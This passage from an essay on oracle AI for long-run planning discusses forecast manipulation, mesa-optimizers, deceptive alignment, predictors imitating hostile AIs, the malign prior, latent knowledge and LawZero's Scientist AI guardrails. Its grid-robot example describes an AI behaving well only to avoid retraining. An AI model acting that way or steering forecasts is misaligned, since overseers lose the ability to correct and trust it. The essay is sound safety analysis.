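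Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately set up the training so that the predictor could benefit from influencing the choice. Without the contest, forecasts for chosen actions became more accurate, but accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise. The planner's results also stopped improving. With the contest, both kinds of accuracy rose and the planner's results kept improving. The contest also reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned to manipulate, and worked faster when the two competing forecasts differed slightly. These results support the basic mechanism, but nobody knows how well the method would work with capable models forecasting real policies.

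### Policies that governments adopt in a crisis

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead a planner. It describes what happens in worlds where policy A is adopted, which may differ from what would happen if we brought A about, because a policy's adoption may be a sign of conditions that the policy didn't cause.

Imagine a government that can order an emergency shutdown of all DNA suppliers. It does so only when a crisis is already under way, such as the theft of a dangerous virus. A crisis happens in one year out of ten, and the government always responds with a shutdown. The chance of a major outbreak that year is:

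| | With a shutdown | Without a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis year | 20% | 40% |
| Calm year | 0.5% | 1% |

The shutdown halves the risk in both kinds of year. But since shutdowns happen only in crises, outbreaks occur in 20% of the years with a shutdown and 1% of the years without one. Those are the correct answers to the first question, and an official who compared them would think shutdowns make outbreaks twenty times as likely. If the government ordered a shutdown regardless of conditions, the risk would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 2.45%. If it never ordered one, the risk would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%.

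Checking the oracle's accuracy wouldn't expose the problem, because 20% and 1% are perfectly calibrated. The two questions have different answers when the government's decision depends on information the oracle lacks. If officials tell the oracle that a crisis has begun, the shutdown is no further evidence of one, and the oracle can compare 20% with 40%. Officials should therefore share everything that will influence their decision, including secret intelligence. They can't do this for decisions decades away, because nobody in 2028 knows what might lead a government to leave the treaty in 2055.

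A lottery would also solve this problem, because a random draw doesn't depend on whether there is a crisis. This is why medical researchers assign treatments at random. Planners who rule out lotteries for irreversible policies therefore lose both a way to reward honesty and a source of evidence about cause and effect. Hudson's contest doesn't replace that evidence, because the planner's choice in Hudson's model depends only on the forecasts, whereas real governments also respond to events.

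An oracle could make a similar mistake about its own advice. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes distinguish causal oracles, which consider only what their predictions cause, from acausal ones, which also consider what their predictions are evidence of. Suppose an acausal oracle has a stake in avoiding outbreaks and isn't sure whether a crisis has begun. It might advise against a shutdown because years in which it recommends one tend to go badly. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignored both kinds of effect, but they say nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce one.

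Even Scientist AI, which lets officials ask what would happen if they brought about a shutdown, needs evidence to answer. In this example, every past crisis included a shutdown, so the 40% figure doesn't come from the historical record. If the true figure were 10%, the record would look the same, yet shutdowns would be doubling the risk in every crisis. More years of the same policy wouldn't show which figure is right. The predictor would have to estimate it from how viruses spread and how suppliers operate, or from countries that kept their suppliers open in a similar crisis.

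## How a question-answering system could acquire goals

Training an oracle only on past questions removes much of its incentive to steer events, but critics argue that it could still end up pursuing goals, or passing on another agent's goals. They give four main arguments, and a design that addresses one may not address the others.

### An oracle that wants to be right

People who propose oracles often assume that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) disputes this. A person who tells a stranger the time doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but she can answer only because she wanted to help, bought a watch and learned as a baby to turn her head. An oracle likewise has to decide what information to gather, how to reason about it and which of countless possible answers to give. The argument runs:

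1. To answer hard questions well, an oracle must have the goal of answering them well.
2. More information, better code and more computing power would all serve that goal, and so would a world that is easier to predict.
3. A sufficiently capable system will look for ways to get whatever serves its goal.
4. A sufficiently capable oracle will therefore try to get these things, even if people don't want it to.

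Yudkowsky's own list covers information, code and better methods of solving problems. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) adds computing power, since an AI that cared about its future errors might bias its predictions to make engineers give it more. Rubi and Johannes point out that the search for predictability could be disastrous, because life is chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

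Forbidding an oracle to affect the world except through its answers raises Bostrom's problem of defining "impact". Yudkowsky imagines an oracle that receives an infinite penalty for any other effect. Its spinning hard drive slightly moves nearby objects, so it incurs the penalty whatever it does, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

The best reply is to challenge the first premise. A system can be trained to be accurate without being given the goal of being accurate. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A chess program does search, but it can go through millions of moves without considering how to obtain a faster computer. Yudkowsky is right that something must direct an oracle's reasoning towards good answers, but this doesn't require the oracle to aim at changing the world.

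Even an oracle that does aim at accuracy may be harmless if it considers one answer at a time. Suppose a false answer today would add 0.3 to its Brier loss but persuade officials to buy it a data centre, which would cut its loss by 0.01 on each of the next 1,000 questions. An oracle that minimised its total loss would lie, because lying would reduce that total by 9.7. An oracle that chose each answer only to make that answer accurate would tell the truth, because the data centre would come too late to help with today's question.

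Researchers call the second oracle myopic. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that many training methods produce myopic oracles by default, but they don't know how to make this more likely. Yudkowsky's argument therefore describes what an oracle with a stake in its long-run accuracy would do, but doesn't settle whether training would produce one. A myopic oracle could still make self-fulfilling forecasts.

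### Goals that arise during training

Training selects a model for its answers, and developers can't directly see how it arrives at them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens if the model works by searching through possible outputs or plans for those that best meet some internal standard. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer. It pursues a goal, though nobody specified that it should.

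They use a simple model to explain why training might favour one. Measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the range of behaviours still under consideration. Training can supply P bits in total, which it has to spread over N kinds of task that each need a different approach. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits of its own every time the model runs. Each kind of task then gets

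(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure that adds 10 bits to each kind of task uses 500 of those bits. With 10 kinds of task, each gets 100 bits without the search procedure and 60 with it. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 1 bit without it and 10.5 with it. In this example, search gives each kind more bits once there are more than 50 kinds of task.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model, but it suggests that a broad oracle is more likely than a narrow one to contain an inner optimiser. An oracle for long-run planning would face a very wide range of questions. Many would be about people, and a model that can reason about how people pursue goals might reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself.

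A search procedure needs a standard for ranking its options, and training may not settle which standard it uses. If developers train a system to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, it could learn to head for doors or for red things. Its behavior would look the same either way until it met a maze with, for example, a blue door and a red chair.

The second argument has three premises: varied tasks favour models that search, search requires a goal, and many goals produce the same good answers in training. The conclusion is that an oracle could answer well throughout its training while pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

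The most worrying version is a model that behaves well to avoid correction, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, a robot moves through a small grid five times. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The developers can retrain it only during the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they retrain it to pursue A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of those runs, it avoids retraining and can reach B on the remaining three.

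This requires three things of the model:

- Its goal must extend beyond the next correction, so that it has something to protect.
- It must know that training is selecting it for some behaviour, and roughly what that behaviour is.
- It must expect the threat of correction to end.

An oracle could pick up the necessary knowledge from its ordinary work. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology shares. Data on current AI would improve its forecasts, but the system might also learn about its own situation from that data. Long-run planners would want their oracle to know a great deal about AI, and they would struggle to detect deception. The oracle could answer every question about the next three months accurately, because developers would correct its mistakes, and distort only its forecasts for 2077.

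The first condition, a goal that outlasts corrections, may be the hardest to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think such goals are most likely when training rewards planning across episodes. Training on separate past questions doesn't reward such planning. They also say the conditions that produce inner optimisers are very poorly understood, and that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous ones.

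Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give a more general reply in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Training tends to favour simple solutions, which gives deception an advantage when the intended goal is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that understands the world, because the goal must still specify what counts as a preference and whose preferences matter, whereas "predict the next observation" adds very little to what the model already knows. A predictor with a hidden goal would therefore be little or no simpler, so they consider a predictor the easiest kind of system to train towards its intended goal. Bengio argues for a similar conclusion on the grounds that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

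The simplicity argument has a gap, noted in the 2023 paper. A predictor also needs an account of where its observations come from and how that process will work in new situations. A deceptive model could skip this and work out in each case which observations it would benefit from predicting. One proposal in the paper is to make data collection as simple as possible, so that the predictor's account is simple too. Nobody has measured which approach is simpler in a large model, so the argument gives a reason for optimism about predictors but no estimate of the risk.

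### Predicting what an agent would say

A predictor can repeat an agent's manipulation without having any goals. The risk arises from conditioning, which means giving a model an observation and asking what is likely in worlds where that observation occurs. With a language model, the prompt is the observation. If the prompt is the title and opening line of a review of the DNA treaty, dated May 2050, the model predicts the text most likely to follow. To do this well, it has to predict what will have happened to the treaty by then. Planners could in principle use such a model to read the best analysis of the next 25 years before anyone has written it.

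But the better the document they ask for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was most likely played by a computer. If the model assigns a high probability to a hostile AI having written the treaty review, an accurate prediction will include whatever that AI would write to mislead its readers. The model could be dangerous even if it is less capable than the AI it imitates, just as a human researcher would be a dangerous adviser if they did their best to say what a hostile superintelligence would say.

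Some invented numbers show how the request affects the risk. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret, and that such an AI could produce any document planners might ask for. Suppose also that people would produce a competent treaty review with probability 1 in 10, and a flawless plan for governing biotechnology with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that the hostile AI wrote the document is then about 1% for the review and about 91% for the plan.

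This risk is greater for predictions of the far future because powerful AIs are more likely to exist by then. If the model assigns a 20% chance to a hostile superintelligence existing in 2060, even the competent review has about a 71% chance of having been written by one. Researchers who want help with a current problem could limit the risk by asking for predictions of the near future, but long-run planners need to ask about the far future. Predictions of a future without hostile AIs are safe to read, but people heading for such a future need less help.

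Hubinger and colleagues report a small sign of the effect in an older model. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", it wrote an ordinary article and attributed it to "an AI writer". This was one sample, and fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

They also doubted that models of that generation were predicting the future at all. The same model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted them with an earlier date. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Such a model might answer a request for a 2050 treaty review with something closer to fiction, which would be less dangerous than a hostile AI's advice but no more useful.

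People could try to rule out AI authors by adding to the prompt, for example by describing a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips but human researchers have carried on working. This can't reduce the risk below the chance that a hostile AI already exists, since such an AI could have faked the evidence in the prompt. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, though a superintelligence might still get people to write what it wanted.

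Splitting a large problem into many modest requests would keep each answer plausible as human work. But if each request independently carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hostile author, planners should expect about one hostile author in every 1,000 requests. They also can't safely feed one answer into the next prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight looks even less like human work.

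The most reliable remedy in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to ask only for work that people could plausibly have produced. That would still be valuable if it gave a government the equivalent of a thousand good analysts, but it gives up the superhuman judgement that makes oracles attractive. Another remedy is to ask for probabilities instead of documents. A predictor estimating the chance that the treaty binds 80 states in 2060 has to account for what future AIs will do, but it doesn't have to write as one of them.

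### Agents inside a predictor's hypotheses

The fourth argument concerns a predictor's prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, assigns a weight to every computer program that could have generated the predictor's data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs get most of the total, but the time a program takes to run has no effect.

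Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior would expose a predictor to manipulation. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in detail:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Some of these beings will realise that their universe's program carries weight in the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior, and will want to influence decisions made elsewhere.
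3. They can simulate our world, match our observations exactly for as long as it suits them, and then change the output just before an important decision.
4. A program that runs their universe and reads off their output may be no longer than one that runs our universe and picks out our data.
5. A predictor using the universal prior would therefore give substantial weight to forecasts that these beings had chosen.

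Xu illustrates the first premise with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. He estimates that specifying the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way to read the output might take 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this kind. Describing the circumstances of one important decision in our world might take a million bytes. The beings' plan to deceive us does not make the program longer, because they think of it themselves.

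One objection is that many groups of beings would want different things, so their influence would cancel out. Xu replies that a single simple universe could have most of the weight for any particular decision. Another objection is that the simulations would take an enormous amount of computation that the beings could use for something else. Xu accepts that this might deter them, but thinks that influence over many universes could be worth the computation.

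A harder objection is that nothing can compute the universal prior. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that beings inside a program couldn't use the prior or simulate anyone using it, so it is unclear how they could look for universes where somebody does. No real oracle could use the prior either, so the malign prior argument applies at most to approximations of it, which may not have the same weakness.

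*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth, long sceptical of the argument, partly changed his mind. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor using it is a machine inside the world it is predicting. Under that prior, the data could come from the middle of a star, so the predictor assigns a low probability to their coming from a camera that belongs to someone making decisions. The hypothesis that distant beings are simulating decision-makers explains such data with little added complexity, so it gets more weight than it deserves.

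Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the beings' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses a little weight each time an important moment passes without interference.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposes a computable version of the prior that uses only programs below a certain length and running time. Its total prediction error has a proven limit. Another reader answers that this limit still permits one false forecast at a crucial moment, which would be enough for a hostile hypothesis to succeed. This is a serious concern with any guarantee based on total or average error when a planner has a single irreversible decision to make.

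Trained neural networks don't use the universal prior, but a related problem could affect them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a predictor that treats its data as coming from any source that fits, including a simulation run by someone else. Such a predictor might try to guess what the simulator would show it next. The paper describes a predictor that ties its data to particular physical sources, such as a given set of websites between given dates, as preferable, but says this would probably be difficult to ensure. Of the four arguments, this one needs the most assumptions and has the least connection to existing systems.

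### The guarded diamond

An oracle with no goals can still fail to report information that it represents internally. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". *Conditioning Predictive Models* retells their main example, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault and developers train a model to predict the camera's footage. The diamond might stay where it is, or a thief might take it and put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage is the same in both cases. To predict it, the model may have represented the thief and the screen, but its output shows only a diamond.

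Asking the model whether the diamond is still there doesn't solve the problem, because developers have to train it to answer. Suppose they use 10,000 cases that people have judged from the footage and other evidence. The model could learn to report either what happened or what a person would believe after seeing the evidence. Both rules give the right answer whenever people judge correctly. They differ only when the evidence misleads people, and then the developers' labels are wrong.

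One of the government's questions about the DNA treaty has the same weakness. The government asked whether inspectors would find a member state in breach by the end of 2040. Suppose that under a strict draft there is a 10% chance that somebody cheats, and inspectors would always detect it. Under a lax draft there is a 40% chance, but inspectors would detect it only one time in ten. An accurate oracle would give a 10% chance of a reported breach under the strict draft and 4% under the lax one. A government that went by those figures would choose the lax draft, even though cheating is four times as likely under it.

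Hubinger and colleagues conclude that using such a predictor directly for planning would probably require some access to its latent knowledge. They look instead for uses that don't need this access, such as predicting what human researchers would write, but this brings back the risk that the predictor will predict what an AI would write instead. Bengio claims a partial solution in which people could trust a predictor's confident statements, given enough data and computing power, although it might still withhold something it knows. He can't completely rule out that the meaning of those statements would drift during training.

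Researchers can test whether auditors can uncover concealed knowledge by teaching a chat model a fact, training it to deny knowing that fact, and asking a second team to recover it. If the team succeeds, its method works in a case where somebody already knew the answer. With a superhuman predictor, nobody would have an answer to check the team's result against. Experiments that teach a model to hide a goal are similarly limited, because they test the auditors without showing how often hidden goals arise by accident.

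If a chat model or an agent concealed a goal that nobody had given it, that would be stronger evidence, but still indirect when applied to a pure predictor. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a model that only predicts text gains little at first from knowing about its own situation, but reinforcement learning can make that knowledge more useful. A model trained to win approval or complete tasks therefore has more opportunity to learn the kind of concealment that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. This difference is less reassuring for an oracle built on a commercial chat model, as many of today's forecasting systems are, because the oracle could inherit whatever the chat model learned.

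## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is the most developed attempt so far to build a predictor with no reason to steer events. Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed it in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, adds a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be safe. Earlier oracle researchers mostly studied how to confine a superintelligence once it existed. Bengio and his colleagues instead want to train the predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

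In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They hope to build a very intelligent system while limiting what it can do and how much it prefers some outcomes to others. The system rewrites its sources to separate facts from claims, trains a predictor on the rewritten text, and uses ordinary program code to decide whether to release each answer.

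### Separating facts from claims

Language models learn by predicting human text, which causes two problems. People write to persuade, entertain or organise one another, so a model that predicts their text also learns how people pursue goals through language. Much of what they write is also false. LawZero's remedy is contextualisation, which means rewriting each source as a true statement. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth".

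The rewritten data contains two kinds of record. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven theorem. A communication record identifies who made a statement, where and when. Most text becomes a communication record. If a DNA supplier announced in March 2028 that it screens every order, the data would record that the company said so, but not whether it was true. If an inspector sent the company a disguised dangerous order and the company refused it, the refusal could be entered as a factual record.

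Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat it. A model trained on the rewritten version would learn more about the people who say it, but the probability it assigns to the claim would not necessarily rise.

### From evidence to probabilities

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after taking all the evidence into account. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that the supplier really does screen every order. A company that screens would say so with probability 99%, but one that doesn't might also say so, with probability 80%. After the announcement, the chance that the company screens is

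0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.55

The announcement is weak evidence because an honest company and a dishonest one would both make it. The refused order is stronger evidence. If companies that screen refuse such an order 95% of the time and others refuse it 10% of the time, the probability that this company screens rises from 55% to 92%. If the company then repeated its claim on a hundred web pages, that probability would hardly change.

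Scientist AI applies the same reasoning to any statement about the world in words, mathematics or code. Bengio and colleagues write the target as P_n(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x given n records. The calculation starts from a prior that covers a very broad range of causal models and favours those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can compute P_n exactly, so the researchers would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. The training penalty is zero only if Q matches P_n on every question.

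They call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the data, the prior and the range of models it considers, and not on what those answers will cause. By this definition, an honest predictor can still be badly wrong.

A second model, the explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help answer a question. If an official asks whether a member state is breaking the DNA treaty, the explainer might suggest the statement "The state has a secret laboratory." Suppose the predictor estimates a 20% chance that the laboratory exists, and a 90% chance of a breach if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a breach is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. The real system would sample several sets of statements and average the results, and the official could read the statements along with the final figure.

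Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates everything the explainer suggests. Mathematicians can likewise check a proof from someone they distrust. If the predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, leaving out the laboratory would make the answer less informative but wouldn't change the 22%. A real predictor would be only approximately consistent, so a bad choice of intermediate statements could still distort its answer.

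The explainer also helps during training, because it has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record contains someone's claim that X. The predictor therefore has to estimate whether people's claims are true, including in fields where the data contains few direct measurements.

### Withholding risky answers

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail compares two predictions: the chance of a harmful event H if the system gives the answer, and the chance if it stays silent. People choose H in advance. For the DNA treaty, it might be an engineered pathogen killing at least a million people. The guardrail compares log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

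log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers set. Suppose α is 0.1 and the chance of the pandemic is 1% if the system stays silent. An answer that raises it to 1.09% adds about 0.09 to the log-odds, so the scaffold releases it. An answer that raises it to 1.5% adds 0.41, so the scaffold withholds it.

Many small increases in risk could still add up to a disaster. If 100 answers each added 0.09 to the log-odds of the pandemic and the effects accumulated, its probability would rise from 1% to about 99%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the risk from all the answers together. But they leave it to the designers of each real system to show that the limit on single answers keeps the total below A_safe.

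The guardrail also relies on silence being the cautious choice. A government facing an outbreak might do much worse without advice, and the paper says such cases need a separate analysis. The paper also does not define harm. It concedes that a definition able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It treats an imperfect definition as good enough here because the definition affects only the guardrail and the paper's analysis of the system, but the guardrail would still miss any harm that the definition left out.

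The scaffold could use the same predictions of harm to choose among several self-consistent forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits the system to the least about the future.

### What training may not reward

The central safety requirement is consequence-invariant training. Training can reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of records, but must never reward, penalise or select it for what its answers bring about. This rules out several common methods:

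- Reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and earns a reward for what happens next.
- Training on human approval, which developers use to make chat models helpful, because it rewards an answer for its effect on the person rating it.
- Training a model to improve its expected future performance, which could reward it for arranging easier questions or more computing power.
- Choosing between versions of a model by how accurate they were after release.

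Choosing a predictor by its accuracy in use can favor one that influences events, even though it looks like ordinary good practice. If a ministry used two versions of a predictor for a year and kept the more accurate one, that version might have done better because its forecasts made events more predictable. The ministry would have to compare the two on fixed past data instead. Developers could add the year's events to the data for a later training run, as long as they recorded them like any other events.

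Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent a predictor's results after release from influencing which predictors are selected in the future. This is much harder to enforce on customers than on a laboratory, so Hudson's warning about governments that keep buying from the company with the best record also applies to Scientist AI.

The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. It could predict that publishing a warning would cause a panic, as long as training never rewarded it for causing or preventing one.

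The paper uses symmetry to make "no stake in outcomes" precise. In an earlier example, a number moves up or down by one, and an oracle could hold it near a target without ever giving a wrong probability. To steer the number to a target of +10 from anywhere below, the oracle has to favour upward moves at both +5 and −5. But up and down are mirror images in this example, so if a predictor with no preference between them favours moving up at +5, it must favour moving down at −5. It therefore can't steer the number to +10 from both places.

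The predictor could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's questions can express, which they do not analyse. A treaty's survival and its collapse are not obvious mirror images, so it is unclear how much protection this would give in politics. Bengio and colleagues also say that it would be hard to tell from a system's answers alone whether its training met the requirement.

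### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards consequences could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answered. It then groups predictors into bands with similar training losses, and defines two quantities:

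- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound holds because, within each band, the dangerous fraction starts at R_shell or less and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed R_shell × C_bad either.

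To use invented values, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead 100 million, the limit rises to one in ten. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, LawZero describes the chance as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The theorem gives no figure, so that description rests on informal arguments that R_shell and C_bad are small.

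The paper also gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt the earlier ones. If training continued until the predictor matched P_n, and the guardrail was good enough when used with P_n, the system would be safe without any assumption about C_bad. But any predictor that people use will be imperfect, and the bound is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

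The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio gives the example of a Go player who needs about 100 good enough moves to win. If only one move in 100 is good enough, a random player wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

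The paper calls this figure illustrative and says that its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends almost entirely on treating the errors as independent. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate the harm that flattery does, could cause every error at once. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, the fraction of dangerous predictors would be at least one in a million, however many conversations the harm required. Neural networks generalise, so a network that gets one question wrong often gets similar questions wrong too. An inner optimiser, the kind of hidden goal-pursuing process described earlier, would be another shared cause of errors.

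Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever the cause, the errors must form a particular pattern while the predictor stays accurate elsewhere, and that few predictors with the same loss will fit that pattern. An appendix makes the argument geometrically. If a predictor's overall error is equally likely to point in any of a million directions, and only 1,000 of them contribute to the harm, their formula gives a chance below one in 10^79,000 that a tenth of the squared error falls on those 1,000. But they accept that dangerous predictors could be far more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely with little change in loss. A flaw shared across many similar questions might produce such errors.

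It is also hard to estimate how common dangerous predictors are among accurate ones. Randomly initialised networks are almost never accurate, so sampling them would reveal little about those that are. If accurate prediction tends to require pursuing goals, the dangerous fraction could be highest among the best predictors. Participants in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* disagree about whether it does. One objects that developers usually make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, with no trapped agent involved. Another answers that the best-fitting model is still likely to pursue goals, because systems that do so are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

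Raymond D makes a related objection to the 2025 proposal's claim that Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation. He argues that a powerful system for generating hypotheses would probably form some about itself, and that any mismatch between its model of the world and reality could act like a persistent goal, even if the system had no hidden goals and made no inaccurate predictions. In the 2026 design, the predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers, so the design doesn't depend on keeping it unaware of itself. The design does require the predictor to keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long-running scheme harder to carry out.

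Training could also favour dangerous predictors by accident, which would make C_bad large. This would happen if some property that training rewards, such as an efficient way of handling many kinds of task, tended to come with dangerous behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour models with an internal search procedure, which suggests one way this could happen. Bengio and colleagues answer that, without any signal about consequences, training does not directly push towards the small group of dangerous predictors.

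The paper proposes testing this on predictors with similar losses. Researchers would choose a measurable stand-in for danger and check whether it correlates with the information that guides training, such as the gradients used to adjust the network. A strong correlation would suggest that C_bad is large. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

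Long-run planning is a particularly hard case for the rarity argument, which applies to harms that require many errors or very large ones. A decision about space settlement might depend on a single answer that is only moderately wrong. If 1% of predictors made that error, 1% would be dangerous, and a larger network would not reduce that fraction.

### What the predictor knows but does not report

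Scientist AI only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. In the example of the guarded diamond, users could ask for the probability that the diamond is in the vault, rather than what an observer would say. The words "diamond" and "vault" appear in many other records, which should help fix their meaning. The predictor also uses the intermediate statements to calculate the final probability, so a misleading explanation should usually make it less accurate.

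Bengio's claim that people could trust the predictor's confident statements covers only statements that are definitely true or false. Most questions about the future have no certain answer, so he suggests asking about the probability instead. For example, "there will be a pandemic" is uncertain, but "the data support a probability of a pandemic between 3% and 5%" is either true or false today. An official could act on a confident answer about the probability if she remembered that it describes what the data support, and that the data might be misleading.

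The paper acknowledges that a network could represent things it can't put into words. Its argument for accuracy applies to typical questions, and it acknowledges that unusual ones may get confident wrong answers. A question about institutions a century from now would be unusual by almost any standard.

A harder problem is that the safety bound uses P_n to classify predictors as dangerous. If the data and the prior led P_n to miss a hazard, a predictor could miss it too and still count as safe. The same would apply if the malign prior argument were right and P_n gave weight to forecasts that hostile beings had chosen. Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms capable of causing serious harm to occupy only a small part of a broad prior, but they don't prove it.

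### Whether anyone can build the rewriting step

Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Measurements can be hard to distinguish from claims. A thermometer reading is a measurement, but it usually reaches a dataset through a report by someone who could have misread or invented it. If developers label too many reports as facts, the predictor will learn to treat mistakes as certain, but if they label too few, it will have few examples of facts to learn from directly.

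Planners would face this problem constantly, because most evidence about politics is what people have said, and nobody can measure a government's intentions directly. The predictor would have to learn what makes a claim true in fields with good measurements, then apply that to diplomacy. The paper treats this as an assumption that needs testing, and suggests checking whether the predictor gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it gives consistent probabilities to contradictory statements.

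An audience member at Bengio's 2025 talk worried that attackers could exploit the rewriting by planting false material. Bengio replied that doubtful text would enter the data only as something a source had said. That should help against false claims, but fake measurements could do more damage. The 2026 paper also doesn't rule out attacks on the rewriting system itself.

The predictor also can't run experiments to fill gaps in its evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. In the earlier example of emergency shutdowns, the records couldn't show whether shutdowns halved the risk of an outbreak or doubled it. Scientist AI should report that uncertainty, but people would have to find the evidence to resolve it.

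### Risks outside the safety argument

The theorem concerns goals that arise inside a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other risks:

- Honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.
- Deliberate misuse by the people who control the system.
- The behaviour of agents that people build on top of the predictor.
- Questions designed to trick the system, including text with hidden instructions.
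- A prior or dataset that someone has designed to push the answers in a harmful direction.
- Interactions between several predictors.

Honest mistakes may be the most serious of these for a government planning 50 years ahead, because there will often be too little data for a good forecast. LawZero's plans to prevent misuse could also make the system less useful. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest refusing questions about the behaviour of agents, so that nobody can ask how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. Taken literally, that rule would stop a planner from asking how a rival government would respond to a treaty.

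In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, Lu and Bengio (2026) recommended in *AI Safety* adding other controls around the predictor, including restricted permissions, monitoring through a separate channel and partly independent checks on its assessments. With these controls, the system's safety no longer depends on the predictor alone.

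### Experiments, cost and timing

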